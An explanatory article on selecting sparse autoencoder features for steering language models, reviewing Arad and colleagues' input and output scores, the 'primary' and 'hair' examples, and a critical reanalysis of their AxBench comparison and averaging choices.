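# Choosing sparse autoencoder features for steering by their output scores

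## Why can a feature that recognises a concept fail to steer a model towards it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a kind of programming error or the word "hair". Researchers use features both to read what a model is processing and to steer it, which means changing the internal state while the model runs so that its text moves towards a chosen concept and stays coherent. Most people have chosen features for steering by looking at the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that this is often why steering fails. They proposed an output score, which measures how amplifying a feature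 changes the model's next-word probabilities, and reported that dropping low-scoring features made SAE steering two to three times better on the AxBench benchmark.

### The residual stream and the dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to produce a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a direction added at layer 8 is carried towards the output and can also affect what each later layer computes.

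The stream is hard to read directly. On the usual account, models store many more concepts than the vector has dimensions, as overlapping directions, and an SAE tries to pull them apart. Its encoder turns a state $x$ into a much longer list of activations $a$, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

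The function $\sigma$ removes negative values, and a penalty during training pushes most of the activations to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An average token activated fewer than 300 features, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the state. The remaining error can be substantial, and it matters again during steering.

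Every feature has two vectors. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the detector, whose dot product with the state determines how strongly the feature activates. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, $d_i$, which the feature adds to the state when it is active. Training makes the two work together to rebuild the state at one layer. The loss that Templeton and colleagues minimised has terms for reconstruction error and sparsity, but none for the words the model goes on to produce, so it doesn't guarantee that a feature with a precise detector also has a decoder direction with a matching effect on the output.

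### What the steering step adds

A simpler way to steer a model, which does not require an SAE, is to add a direction called a steering vector to the residual stream at some layer. A common method, DiffMean, computes this vector by taking the average state over texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average state over texts that do not. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that replaces the model's state $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the vector and $\alpha$ the strength. DiffMean needs example texts for every concept, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary from unlabelled text and the user then searches it for a suitable entry.

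The best-known demonstration of steering uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature found by Templeton and colleagues. When they held its activation at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They had interpreted the feature only from the texts that activate it, so it was encouraging that its effect matched their interpretation.

Arad and colleagues steer in a similar way. They run a prompt up to layer $l$, encode the state there, and find the largest activation in the resulting list, $a_{\max}$. They add $s \cdot a_{\max}$ to the activation of the chosen feature $i$, where $s$ is the steering factor, and leave the other activations alone. Then they decode, and the forward pass continues from the new state. Since the decoder is linear, that state is

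$$\Phi(x) = \hat{x} + s \cdot a_{\max} \cdot d_i$$

If the strongest feature at some position has an activation of 50 and $s$ is 2, the edit adds 100 times the decoder direction $d_i$. The detector has no part in this term, so how well the feature recognises its concept doesn't affect what is added.

The formula also uses the SAE's reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, instead of the original state, $x$. Arad and colleagues don't add back what the SAE failed to capture, so the model would run on a slightly wrong state even at $s = 0$. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, set the chosen activation to a multiple of the largest one, and noted that their edited state also contains the SAE's error as well as the intervention. Wu and colleagues avoided this error by adding the decoder direction to the original state. They also scaled their steering factor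 by the largest activation on record for the chosen feature, whereas Arad and colleagues scale by whichever activation is largest at the moment, so a factor of 10 in one paper isn't equivalent to a factor of 10 in the other.

### The logit lens

To say whether steering worked, one needs to know which words a feature ought to produce. Arad and colleagues get them from the logit lens, a shortcut that takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Applied to a decoder direction, it gives

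$$\ell(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

where LN is the final normalisation. The 20 tokens with the highest values then stand for the feature's concept.

The shortcut captures roughly what $d_i$ would do if it went straight down the residual stream to the output, and ignores everything the layers in between would compute from it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributed this partly to representations that drift from layer to layer. Arad and colleagues anticipated this concern, and found features as early as layers 0 and 1 whose top tokens form a coherent list and match the tokens that activate them. This is decent evidence that the list identifies the word a direction is about, but no evidence that adding the direction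 makes the model write that word.

### "Primary" and "hair"

Two features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, show that a feature can recognise a concept without steering the model towards it. One is feature 9508 at layer 8. Its top logit-lens tokens are variants of "primary", and 82% of the tokens that activate it most strongly are among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. By the usual standard it is an excellent "primary" feature. Arad and colleagues amplified it while the model continued the words "She saw a". At low strength the model wrote about a woman dressed in black. At medium strength it wrote about a teacher, which the paper counts as no effect. At high strength the text collapsed into "school school school", with "primary" appearing only occasionally, so counting the teacher as no effect was perhaps generous.

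Feature 8827 at layer 22 has variants of "hair" as its top tokens. None of the tokens that activate it most strongly are among its top 20, so someone who matched features to words by their activating tokens would miss it. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength still made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Steering too strongly ruined the text here too, but the model repeated the intended word, "hair".

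These examples are hand-picked, and they differ in depth as well as in behaviour, with 17 layers after layer 8 and only three after layer 22. The paper's further samples are a little closer in depth. A feature for "exposure" at layer 16 left the model writing about children's breakfasts, while features for "profile" and "crime" at layer 19 produced sensible sentences about profile pictures and murder. But the "exposure" sample is weaker evidence than it looks because it used a steering factor of 0.2, the lowest that Arad and colleagues tried.

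Steering with a layer 8 feature that detects the word "primary" makes the model write "school", probably because of how the residual stream changes across layers. At each position, it starts out as information about the token just read and has to become a prediction of the next token by the last layer. When "primary" appears in ordinary text, the feature fires, and the later layers have learned what tends to follow that word. Steering adds the same direction at positions where the word never appeared. The later layers respond much as they always do and predict "school". Because the edit is still in force at the next position, they predict "school" again. A feature that means "the last word was *primary*" and one that means "the next word is *primary*" could easily end up with the same label, but only the second would make the model write "primary".

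Other features behave the same way. When Arad and colleagues amplified a layer-18 feature whose top token is "contact", the model completed the stock phrase, writing "lenses" over and over. Amplifying a layer-17 feature for "long" likewise produced "term".

Templeton and colleagues had seen something similar with less wordlike features. One of these features responds to errors in code. When they amplified it on a correct program, Claude produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on a buggy program, Claude gave the output that the corrected program would have produced. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers, and amplifying it led Claude to report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. When a feature was amplified, Claude behaved as if what the feature responds to were present in the text it had read.

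This account is based only on the model's output text, because Arad and colleagues did not trace the computation through the later layers. It does help explain the Golden Gate Bridge example. A passage that mentions the bridge will usually go on mentioning it, so a model that acts as if it had just read about the bridge will write about it. Recognising and producing may be nearly the same for a topic, but they differ for a word that is naturally followed by a different word.

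### Choosing features by what activates them

SAE features come without labels, and there are far too many to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline to describe them automatically. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens, collected 40 short excerpts that activate each feature, and had a language model describe what the excerpts share, at an estimated $200 per million features. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts similar descriptions. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept can search these descriptions and take the closest match, but nobody amplifies the feature to see its effect when making them.

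By late 2024 several groups had noticed that a feature that recognises a concept can fail to steer a model towards it. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% across the usable range of strengths, but it raised the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by about 22%, while a feature about immigration shifted them by 4%. The researchers had chosen features by the contexts that activate them, and saw no inherent reason why those contexts should correspond to how steering changes the model's behaviour.

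Paulo and colleagues introduced the term "output feature" for a feature that causes a property of the model's output which is easy to explain in natural language. Their example, from layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. They also scored descriptions of features in two ways, by how well they predict where a feature activates and by how well they match the text the model writes under intervention. Across features at that layer, the two scores had a slight negative correlation. A weak correlation at one layer proves little about SAEs in general, but it doesn't support the habit of using the first score as a stand-in for the second.

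Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, described features by their effect on the model's output. One method starts from a feature's logit-lens tokens, and another amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose logits change most. To test a description, they showed a judge model three sets of steered text and asked which set the description fitted, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, descriptions from logit-lens tokens succeeded 57% of the time, a modest improvement on the 49% for descriptions from text that activates the feature. One feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so a description of only its input or only its output would be of little use.

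They also compared descriptions from activating text and from logit-lens tokens by hand for 100 features. The two were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, the descriptions overlapped or complemented each other. The sample probably understates how often the two diverge, because it included only descriptions that had passed tests on both the input and the output side.

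AxBench, also published in January 2025, compared SAE steering with prompting, finetuning and several kinds of steering vector. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were "not competitive". They had taken their concepts and features from Neuronpedia's labels, and they attributed the poor results at least partly to the quality of those labels. To address this, they also searched for the feature whose activations best separated texts with each concept from texts without it. These features detected the concepts much better than the original ones but steered slightly worse.

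Arad and colleagues attributed this to poor feature selection. They thought the dictionaries already contained features that steer well, but the benchmark had tested too many that do not. The dispute continued in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench with its own selection method.

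## How are the input and output scores computed, and what do they find?

Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores so they could sort features before steering with them. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction. The input score compares these tokens with the ones that activate the feature, and the output score compares them with what the model predicts when the feature is amplified.

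### The input score

The input score needs no new run of the model, because Neuronpedia already stores text that strongly activates each feature. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences per feature, found the token in each sentence where the activation peaks, and counted how many of these peak tokens are on the list. If $T$ is the collection of peak tokens and $\ell$ is the list of 20, the score is

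$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The reported scores only make sense if repeated tokens in $T$ count each time, although the paper calls $T$ a set. The "primary" feature's score of 0.822 is 37/45, and a list of 20 tokens can't contain 37 different ones. Most of the other scores are also multiples of 1/45, so the usual sample was probably 45 sentences, and each sentence changes the score by about 0.02.

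The stored text comes from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. That is plenty for a feature like "contact", which Neuronpedia lists as active on 0.087% of tokens, or roughly 4,100 tokens in a sample this size. It may be too little for a feature that responds to something rare.

A high input score means that the detector and the decoder direction point to the same words. A low one is harder to interpret, because a feature can recognise a concept well and still score low. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. One of their examples, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. If the logit lens also lists destinations for this feature, its input score could be close to zero even though it recognises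 tourism well. The "hair" feature's score of zero might have a similar cause. A feature that prepares the model to write "hair" should be active on the word before it, and that word wouldn't be on the logit lens's list.

### The output score

The output score requires an intervention:

1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and record the probability of every possible next token.
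2. Run it again with the feature amplified at a steering factor of 10, and record the probabilities again.
3. In each run, find which of the 20 listed tokens ranks best. Call it $\ell^*$, its rank $r$ and its probability $p$.
4. Multiply $p$ by a factor that shrinks slightly as the rank gets worse.
5. Subtract the unsteered result from the steered one.

For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, this gives

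$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Take an invented example with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which is the size of Gemma-2-2B's. Suppose the best-placed token starts at rank 5,000 with a probability of 0.00001, and amplifying the feature moves it to rank 1 with a probability of 0.80. Then

$$P_{\text{unsteered}} = \left(1 - \frac{5{,}000}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.00001 \approx 0.0000098$$

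$$P_{\text{steered}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.80 \approx 0.799997$$

and the output score is 0.799987, or about 0.80.

The rank factor always makes almost no difference to the score. If a token has rank $r$, at least $r$ tokens (counting itself) are at least as probable as it is, so its probability $p$ is at most $1/r$. The factor subtracts $p \cdot r/|V|$, which is at most $1/|V|$, or about 0.000004. That could matter only for features like "primary", whose score of 0.000005 is already effectively zero. In practice, the output score is the rise in the probability of the most likely token on the list.

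Scoring by only one token favours features for a single word over features for a theme. A feature that gives "crime", "corruption", "violence" and "fraud" a probability of 0.2 each scores about 0.2, while a feature that puts the same total on "hair" scores 0.8. In an example from the paper that fits this pattern, a layer-18 feature whose top tokens include "activism", "activists" and "protest" scores only 0.142, but steering with it produced a sentence about civil activism and the peace movement.

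The steering factor of 10 is also larger than the factors that gave the best text in the paper's examples, which were 1.6 for "crime", 4 for "profile" and 6 for "activism". The "hair" feature's score of 0.808 means that very strong steering makes the model about 81% likely to continue "In my experience," with some form of "hair", which would make a bad sentence. The score shows that the feature can make the model produce its word, but one has to generate text to learn whether the word fits naturally under weaker steering.

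### What it costs to score a dictionary

Arad and colleagues note that one forward pass per feature is enough, because the listed tokens are usually so unlikely after a neutral prompt that the unsteered run gives almost nothing to subtract. This shortcut could fail for common words. For example, one layer-0 feature has "she", "It" and "we" among its top tokens, and "we" is a natural continuation of "In my experience,". Skipping the unsteered run also saves little computation, since the run is the same for every feature and only has to be done once.

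Scoring takes a reported average of 6 seconds per feature on a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor. The dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer, so scoring one layer would take about 27 hours at that rate, and all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B about a month. Six seconds is long for one pass over a three-word prompt in a model this small, so much of it is probably overhead that processing features in batches would reduce. Scoring ten candidate features for a concept would take only a minute.

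### Effects that the score leaves out

The formula suggests that the score would miss some effects, though Arad and colleagues didn't test this. The most obvious are effects that no listed token expresses. A feature might make the model more formal, more evasive or more likely to flatter the user without raising the probability of any particular word. Templeton and colleagues' code-error feature made Claude produce an error message, and it isn't clear that 20 tokens would capture that. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, avoided the list by measuring how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, whatever they are.

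The score also measures only the first token. In English, a bare noun rarely comes straight after "In my experience,", so a feature for "crime" could lead the model to write "the" first and mention crime a few words later. That feature would steer well but score poorly. The strong steering factor probably reduces this problem by overriding grammar, but it won't help with a feature that changes the direction of a whole sentence.

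Finally, the output score depends on a single neutral prompt, three words of ordinary prose. A feature that closes brackets in computer code may have no recognisable effect there. Liu and colleagues instead amplify features in texts that already activate them, because they want to know what a feature does in its usual setting. That makes sense for explaining a feature, but the neutral prompt is closer to how people steer, since they usually want to introduce a concept that the text doesn't yet contain. Testing a few more neutral prompts would show how much the score varies, but would take proportionally more compute.

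### Scores from the first layer to the last

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for features in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They randomly sampled 100 features per layer from the residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained for these models. This gave 2,600 features for the 2B model and 4,200 for the 9B model.

The same pattern appeared in both models:

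| Part of the model | Input scores | Output scores |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | High | Near zero |
| Between the half and two-thirds marks | Low | Low |
| Last third | Near zero | Much higher |

Arad and colleagues conclude that early features mostly detect patterns in the text, late features mostly promote words, and those in between may play some intermediate role. They note that earlier research on individual neurons also found that neurons promoting particular words appear after about half the model's depth.

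Most features in the survey score very low, so a score can be much higher than the others and still be small. A threshold of 0.01 excludes about 60% of the features. Jørgensen and Hansen, who worked with larger dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, looked at the distribution of scores and chose a threshold of 0.001 to keep only a small subset of the best features. In their sample, a feature stands out if it raises its word's probability by a tenth of a percentage point.

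Middle-layer features might score low on both measures because their logit lens lists are poor, whatever the features themselves do. Both scores depend on the list of tokens that the logit lens produces for a feature, and Liu and colleagues argue that what this list shows varies with depth. In shallow layers, it often repeats the tokens that activate the feature. In deep layers, it comes closer to the real effect of steering. In middle layers, they found that neither the list nor the activating text was a reliable guide to that effect.

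At the last layer, a high output score partly follows from how the score is computed. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain between the edit and the output, and the logit lens applies the same two steps to the decoder direction. With a steering factor of 10, the added direction probably dominates the state, so the model's prediction should look much like the feature's logit lens list. A feature could still score low there if its probability is spread over many tokens. This doesn't make late features worse for steering, since a direct route to the output is useful if the goal is a particular word, but it makes the rise in output scores weaker evidence that the role of features changes.

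Some evidence also suggests that early and middle features affect the output in ways the output score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues rated their agent's descriptions of features by how much of the rise in token logits each description explained, with a penalty for covering tokens that the feature suppressed. The maximum is 1, and the descriptions averaged 0.68 at layer 0, 0.66 at layer 12 and 0.70 at layer 24. So features at all three depths promoted groups of tokens that a short description could largely capture. However, the agent had up to ten rounds to improve its descriptions against this same measure. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so the effects at layer 12 could be real but too weak for steering.

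### Features that score high on both

When Arad and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, most features lay close to one axis or the other. Only a few "hybrid" features scored high on both. This is partly because the two scores peak in layers at opposite ends of the model.

Liu and colleagues compared the input and output meanings of 215 features whose descriptions had passed their tests on both sides. In 70.7% of cases the two meanings were not equivalent. Usually they were related, as with tourism and Malibu, but in 7% of cases the researchers could not establish a connection. The remaining 29.3% had equivalent meanings. That is more than "a few", but two descriptions can have the same meaning without sharing any tokens, and the comparison did not require a strong effect on the output. Two researchers who independently labelled 40 features agreed on 70% of them, so the categories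 are also somewhat blurry.

A hybrid sounds like the ideal feature for steering, since it both recognises a word and has a measurable effect on the output. The examples from Gemma-2-2B suggest otherwise:

| Layer | Top tokens are forms of | Input score | Output score | Word that appeared in the steered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "have" | 0.911 | 0.126 | "been" |
| 13 | "enter" | 0.778 | 0.387 | "into" |
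| 17 | "long" | 0.867 | 0.354 | "term" |
| 18 | "contact" | 0.867 | 0.215 | "lenses" |
| 20 | "mission" | 0.867 | 0.299 | "statement" |

For instance, the model wrote "I believe the answer been found so far" when steered with the layer-3 feature. These features behave like the "primary" feature, which made the model write "school".

Yet "primary" has an output score of practically zero, while "contact" scores 0.215. The difference seems to come from their token lists. The ten highest tokens that Neuronpedia shows for the "contact" feature are all forms of "contact". So are the first ten on Arad and colleagues' list, but "lenses" is 18th on that list. The output score uses whichever of the 20 listed tokens is most likely, so a feature that promotes "lenses" gets a good score even if "contact" never appears. "School" is apparently not on the list for "primary", so promoting it doesn't raise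 the score. Whether such a feature passes the test may depend on whether its companion word is in the top 20.

This matters to anyone who selects features by label. Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of the "contact" feature all mention "contact", and its output score is far above that of most features, so a user who checked both would have reason to choose it, then find that steering produces "lenses". Recording which token produced the score would be an easy precaution, since the calculation already identifies that token.

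To find out whether the examples are typical, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose "contact" makes up one word in 10,000 and "lenses" one in 100,000. By chance, the pair would occur once in a billion. If it occurs once in 10 million, that is 100 times as often, and the PMI is about 6.6. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they do so less often.

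Arad and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the tokens the steered model wrote and each feature's top logit-lens token, using existing figures from a collection of web text. They counted an input or output score of at least 0.1 as high. Features with a high output score and a low input score had a negative average PMI, probably because they make the model write the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself in normal text. Features with a high input score had a significantly higher PMI whether or not their output score was high, which is consistent with their promoting words that accompany the concept word.

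The test supports the explanation from "contact" and "lenses", but it is small. Hybrids are a minority of features, and the test could only use pairs with an existing PMI value, which left between 100 and 200 pairs per model. Arad and colleagues conclude that hybrids "may be less favorable for steering". If so, a high output score is a better sign for steering when the input score is low.

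## How much does filtering by output score improve steering?

Arad and colleagues tested the output score by dropping low-scoring features and checking whether the rest steered better on average. They used their own measure first, which counts words, and then AxBench, where a language model judges the text. Average steering performance improved in both tests, but on AxBench much of the improvement appeared before they filtered out any features.

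### Counting the listed words

For each feature, they had the model continue 50 neutral openings, such as "The legend goes that" and "Back in the day,", for up to 20 tokens. They repeated this at 12 steering factors from 0.2 to 20, which made 600 texts per feature. In each text, they counted how often the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens appeared, the same tokens used in the output score. They called the average count over the 50 texts at each factor "generation success".

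One sample from the "profile" feature is a sensible sentence about how "a profile picture in your profile is helpful". It contains the listed word twice, so it counts as 2. A text that only repeats "hair" could reach 20, so a higher count isn't always better. Arad and colleagues therefore threw out any steering factor that gave an average above 3, a limit they based on early experiments. From the remaining factors, they took the one with the highest value of

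$$\frac{\text{generation success}}{\text{perplexity}}$$

Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model, in this case Gemma-2-9B, to predict a text, and fluent text usually has a low value. The ratio is higher for a factor that brings in the listed words without ruining the sentence. But endless repetition is also easy to predict, so the ratio alone could favour broken text. The limit of 3 probably helps prevent that.

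The ranges below span the two Gemma models:

| Features kept | Mean generation success |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5–0.6 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | About 0.9–1.0 |
| Output score of at least 0.9 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Later layers only, no filter | About 0.8 |
| Later layers only, highest output scores | 1.1–1.4 |

As a control, Arad and colleagues also removed features at random, ten times for each subset size, and found no significant improvement. The gain from filtering by output score is therefore unlikely to be just luck in small samples. Otherwise the control is weak, since removing features at random shouldn't change the average.

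The comparison within later layers is more informative, because high output scores are concentrated late in the model and the filter might only be selecting late layers indirectly. To check, Arad and colleagues looked at layers 16 to 25 of the 2B model and 24 to 41 of the 9B model. These layers hold about 40% of the features, roughly the share that passes the 0.01 threshold. Ignoring the earlier layers, without computing any scores, would raise the average from about 0.55 to 0.8, which is more than half of the gain from the 0.01 threshold. Filtering by output score within the later layers raises the average further, so the score provides information beyond depth.

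### The same word list on both sides

We should expect the output score and generation success to rise together because they are measured in similar ways. Both depend on the same list of tokens and the same kind of edit, and the output score's prompt, "In my experience,", is one of the 50 openings.

The two measures also share flaws. When the "contact" feature makes the model write "lenses" five times in one sentence, generation success counts five hits. Both measures miss effects that none of the listed words express. Agreement between them doesn't rule out either problem.

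The first test is still useful because it shows that one forward pass at a single strong setting predicts the outcome of 600 generated texts, which take much more compute to produce. A word the model produces under very strong steering might not have appeared under milder steering. But the test takes the word list as the target, while a person who wants to steer usually starts from a concept. Testing whether steering produces that concept requires a description of it that doesn't come from the logit lens, and a judge who hasn't seen the list.

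### How AxBench scores a method

For each layer they tested in AxBench, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of Neuronpedia's feature labels and used each label as a concept, creating a dataset called Concept500. The basic SAE method steers toward each concept using the feature that the label describes. The methods that learn from examples get 144 per concept. Half are responses that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half are ordinary responses from the model to be steered.

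The steered model then answers ordinary instructions, and a language model judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores zero. An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. The test is demanding for steering because the model has to include a concept that may be unrelated to the instruction. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering factor and five others to evaluate it.

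Arad and colleagues ran the SAE part of this test again on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using all 1,000 pairs of concept and feature from layers 20 and 31. They compared their results with the figures that Wu and colleagues had published for the other methods:

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a prompt, written by another model, that asks for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
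| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the model's internal states | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average states with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE in AxBench | Amplifies the feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
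| SAE-A in AxBench | Amplifies the feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE rerun, no filter | Amplifies the feature with the matching label | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE rerun, output score ≥ 0.0001 | Same, without the lowest-scoring features | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE rerun, output score ≥ 0.001 | Same | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE rerun, output score ≥ 0.01 | Same | 0.338 | 0.454 |
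| SAE rerun, output score ≥ 0.1 | Same | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering helps at both layers. This test gives better evidence than the first because the judge rates the text against a label that somebody else produced. The labels come from text that activates the features, so the output score isn't directly based on them.

At layer 20, however, the average doesn't rise steadily with the threshold. It falls from 0.373 to 0.338 when the threshold goes from 0.001 to 0.01. Since the higher threshold only removes features, those with scores between 0.001 and 0.01 must have steered better on average than those above 0.01. The average then jumps to 0.546 at the highest threshold. Few features may be left at that threshold, because layer 20 is just inside the first half of the 42-layer model, where most output scores are close to zero. Without margins of error, it is hard to know how reliable this increase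 is.

### "Competitive" or "matching"?

With a threshold of 0.1, the SAE features beat DiffMean at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31. They lose to LoRA, LoReFT and prompting at both layers, and prompting scores about twice as high as they do.

Arad and colleagues write that at layer 20 their features reach 90.7% of the performance of the best representation-based method, meaning one that steers through the model's internal states. This appears to be a mistake, because the SAE score of 0.546 is 90.7% of the 0.602 scored by LoRA, which changes the model's weights. The best representation-based score is ReFT-r1's 0.630, and 0.546 is 86.7% of that. LoReFT also works on internal states, although Wu and colleagues class it as finetuning. The SAE features reach 70% of LoReFT's score at layer 20 and 62% at layer 31.

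The preprint's abstract describes the filtered SAEs as "competitive with supervised methods". Arad and colleagues published a version in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and its abstract describes them as "matching the performance of existing supervised methods". The preprint's results fit the first wording much better. "Matching" is accurate for ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but not for LoRA or LoReFT at either layer.

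### How much of the gain comes from the filter

The reported improvement of two to three times compares the filtered result with the SAE result in AxBench. But the rerun scored higher than AxBench even with no filter, so the improvement has two parts:

| Step | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test without a filter | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Filtering at 0.1 | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
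| Both together | 2.9 times | 3.4 times |

At layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the improvement. At layer 31, most of the improvement came from rerunning the test, and the filter added about a fifth. The filter may have a smaller effect at layer 31 because more of that layer's features already affect the output strongly, leaving fewer to remove. The smaller effect is also consistent with the "rather modest" gain that Jørgensen and Hansen later found from the score in their own selection method.

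Filtering by itself improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other, so the "two to three times better" figure does not measure the effect of selection alone.

### Why the rerun scored higher

Arad and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the higher unfiltered scores. Wu and colleagues had not released the instructions they sampled, so the rerun used different ones, and ratings from an outside language model can be unstable. The second reason is plausible because Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that fully matched a concept but still got a concept rating of zero under AxBench's procedure.

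The two papers' methods also differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic that may give higher scores to the same outputs. AxBench took all its steering instructions from one general collection, Alpaca-Eval. The rerun used instructions from Dolly for text concepts, school mathematics problems for mathematical concepts, and Alpaca-Eval only for programming concepts. It is probably easier to work a mathematical concept into the answer to a mathematics problem than into a general answer. The steering edit and the scaling of the factor also differed.

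The order of averaging also differs, which can make a large difference. Wu and colleagues define the harmonic mean for each answer, and the benchmark then averages these means over answers. Arad and colleagues describe first averaging each of the three ratings over a concept's five test answers, then taking the harmonic mean.

Suppose the steered model gives two fluent answers. One ignores the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2, and the other ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2. Scored one at a time, each gets zero, so the average is zero. If one averages the ratings first, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the overall score is

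$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{2}} = 1.2$$

That is higher than prompting's average in AxBench, even though the model never did what the test requires. The example is extreme, but for the same ratings, averaging first can never give a lower score, and it gives a higher one whenever good and bad ratings fall on different answers. Steering often produces this pattern, because a strong edit brings in the concept but makes the model follow the instruction less well. If both papers describe their calculations accurately, the order of averaging alone could explain much of the gap between the original result and the rerun.

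These differences matter most for the comparison with other methods. Arad and colleagues did not rerun ReFT-r1, LoRA or DiffMean, so they tested the SAE features with a different judge, different instructions and probably a more lenient formula. Even without a filter, the SAE features' score at layer 31 is 97% of ReFT-r1's. These changes raised the SAEs' score by 180%, and if they raised ReFT-r1's by just 18%, it would again score higher than the filtered features.

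### How the choice of steering factor favours some features

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is much cleaner because both went through the same rerun. Its one remaining problem comes from how Arad and colleagues chose steering factors.

Wu and colleagues chose the steering factor with the best overall score from the judge. The rerun tried 14 factors from 0.4 to 100 on five instructions per concept, but picked the one with the highest generation success divided by perplexity, as in the first test. This is much cheaper because the judge rates only the five final answers. The scoring cost $65 in total.

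But the rule depends on the logit lens list again. If none of a feature's listed tokens appear at any factor, the ratio is zero every time and the choice is arbitrary. Most such features will have low output scores. Some of them might have steered reasonably well at a better factor. Their poor results would then be partly due to the rule, and the filter would look more useful than it is. Letting the judge choose the factors could shrink the gains of 1.9 and 1.2 times, though it's hard to guess by how much.

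However, choosing steering factors without the judge probably lowered the rerun's scores overall, because the rule does not favor factors whose outputs follow the instruction. The rerun still scored higher than AxBench.

### The concepts that disappear

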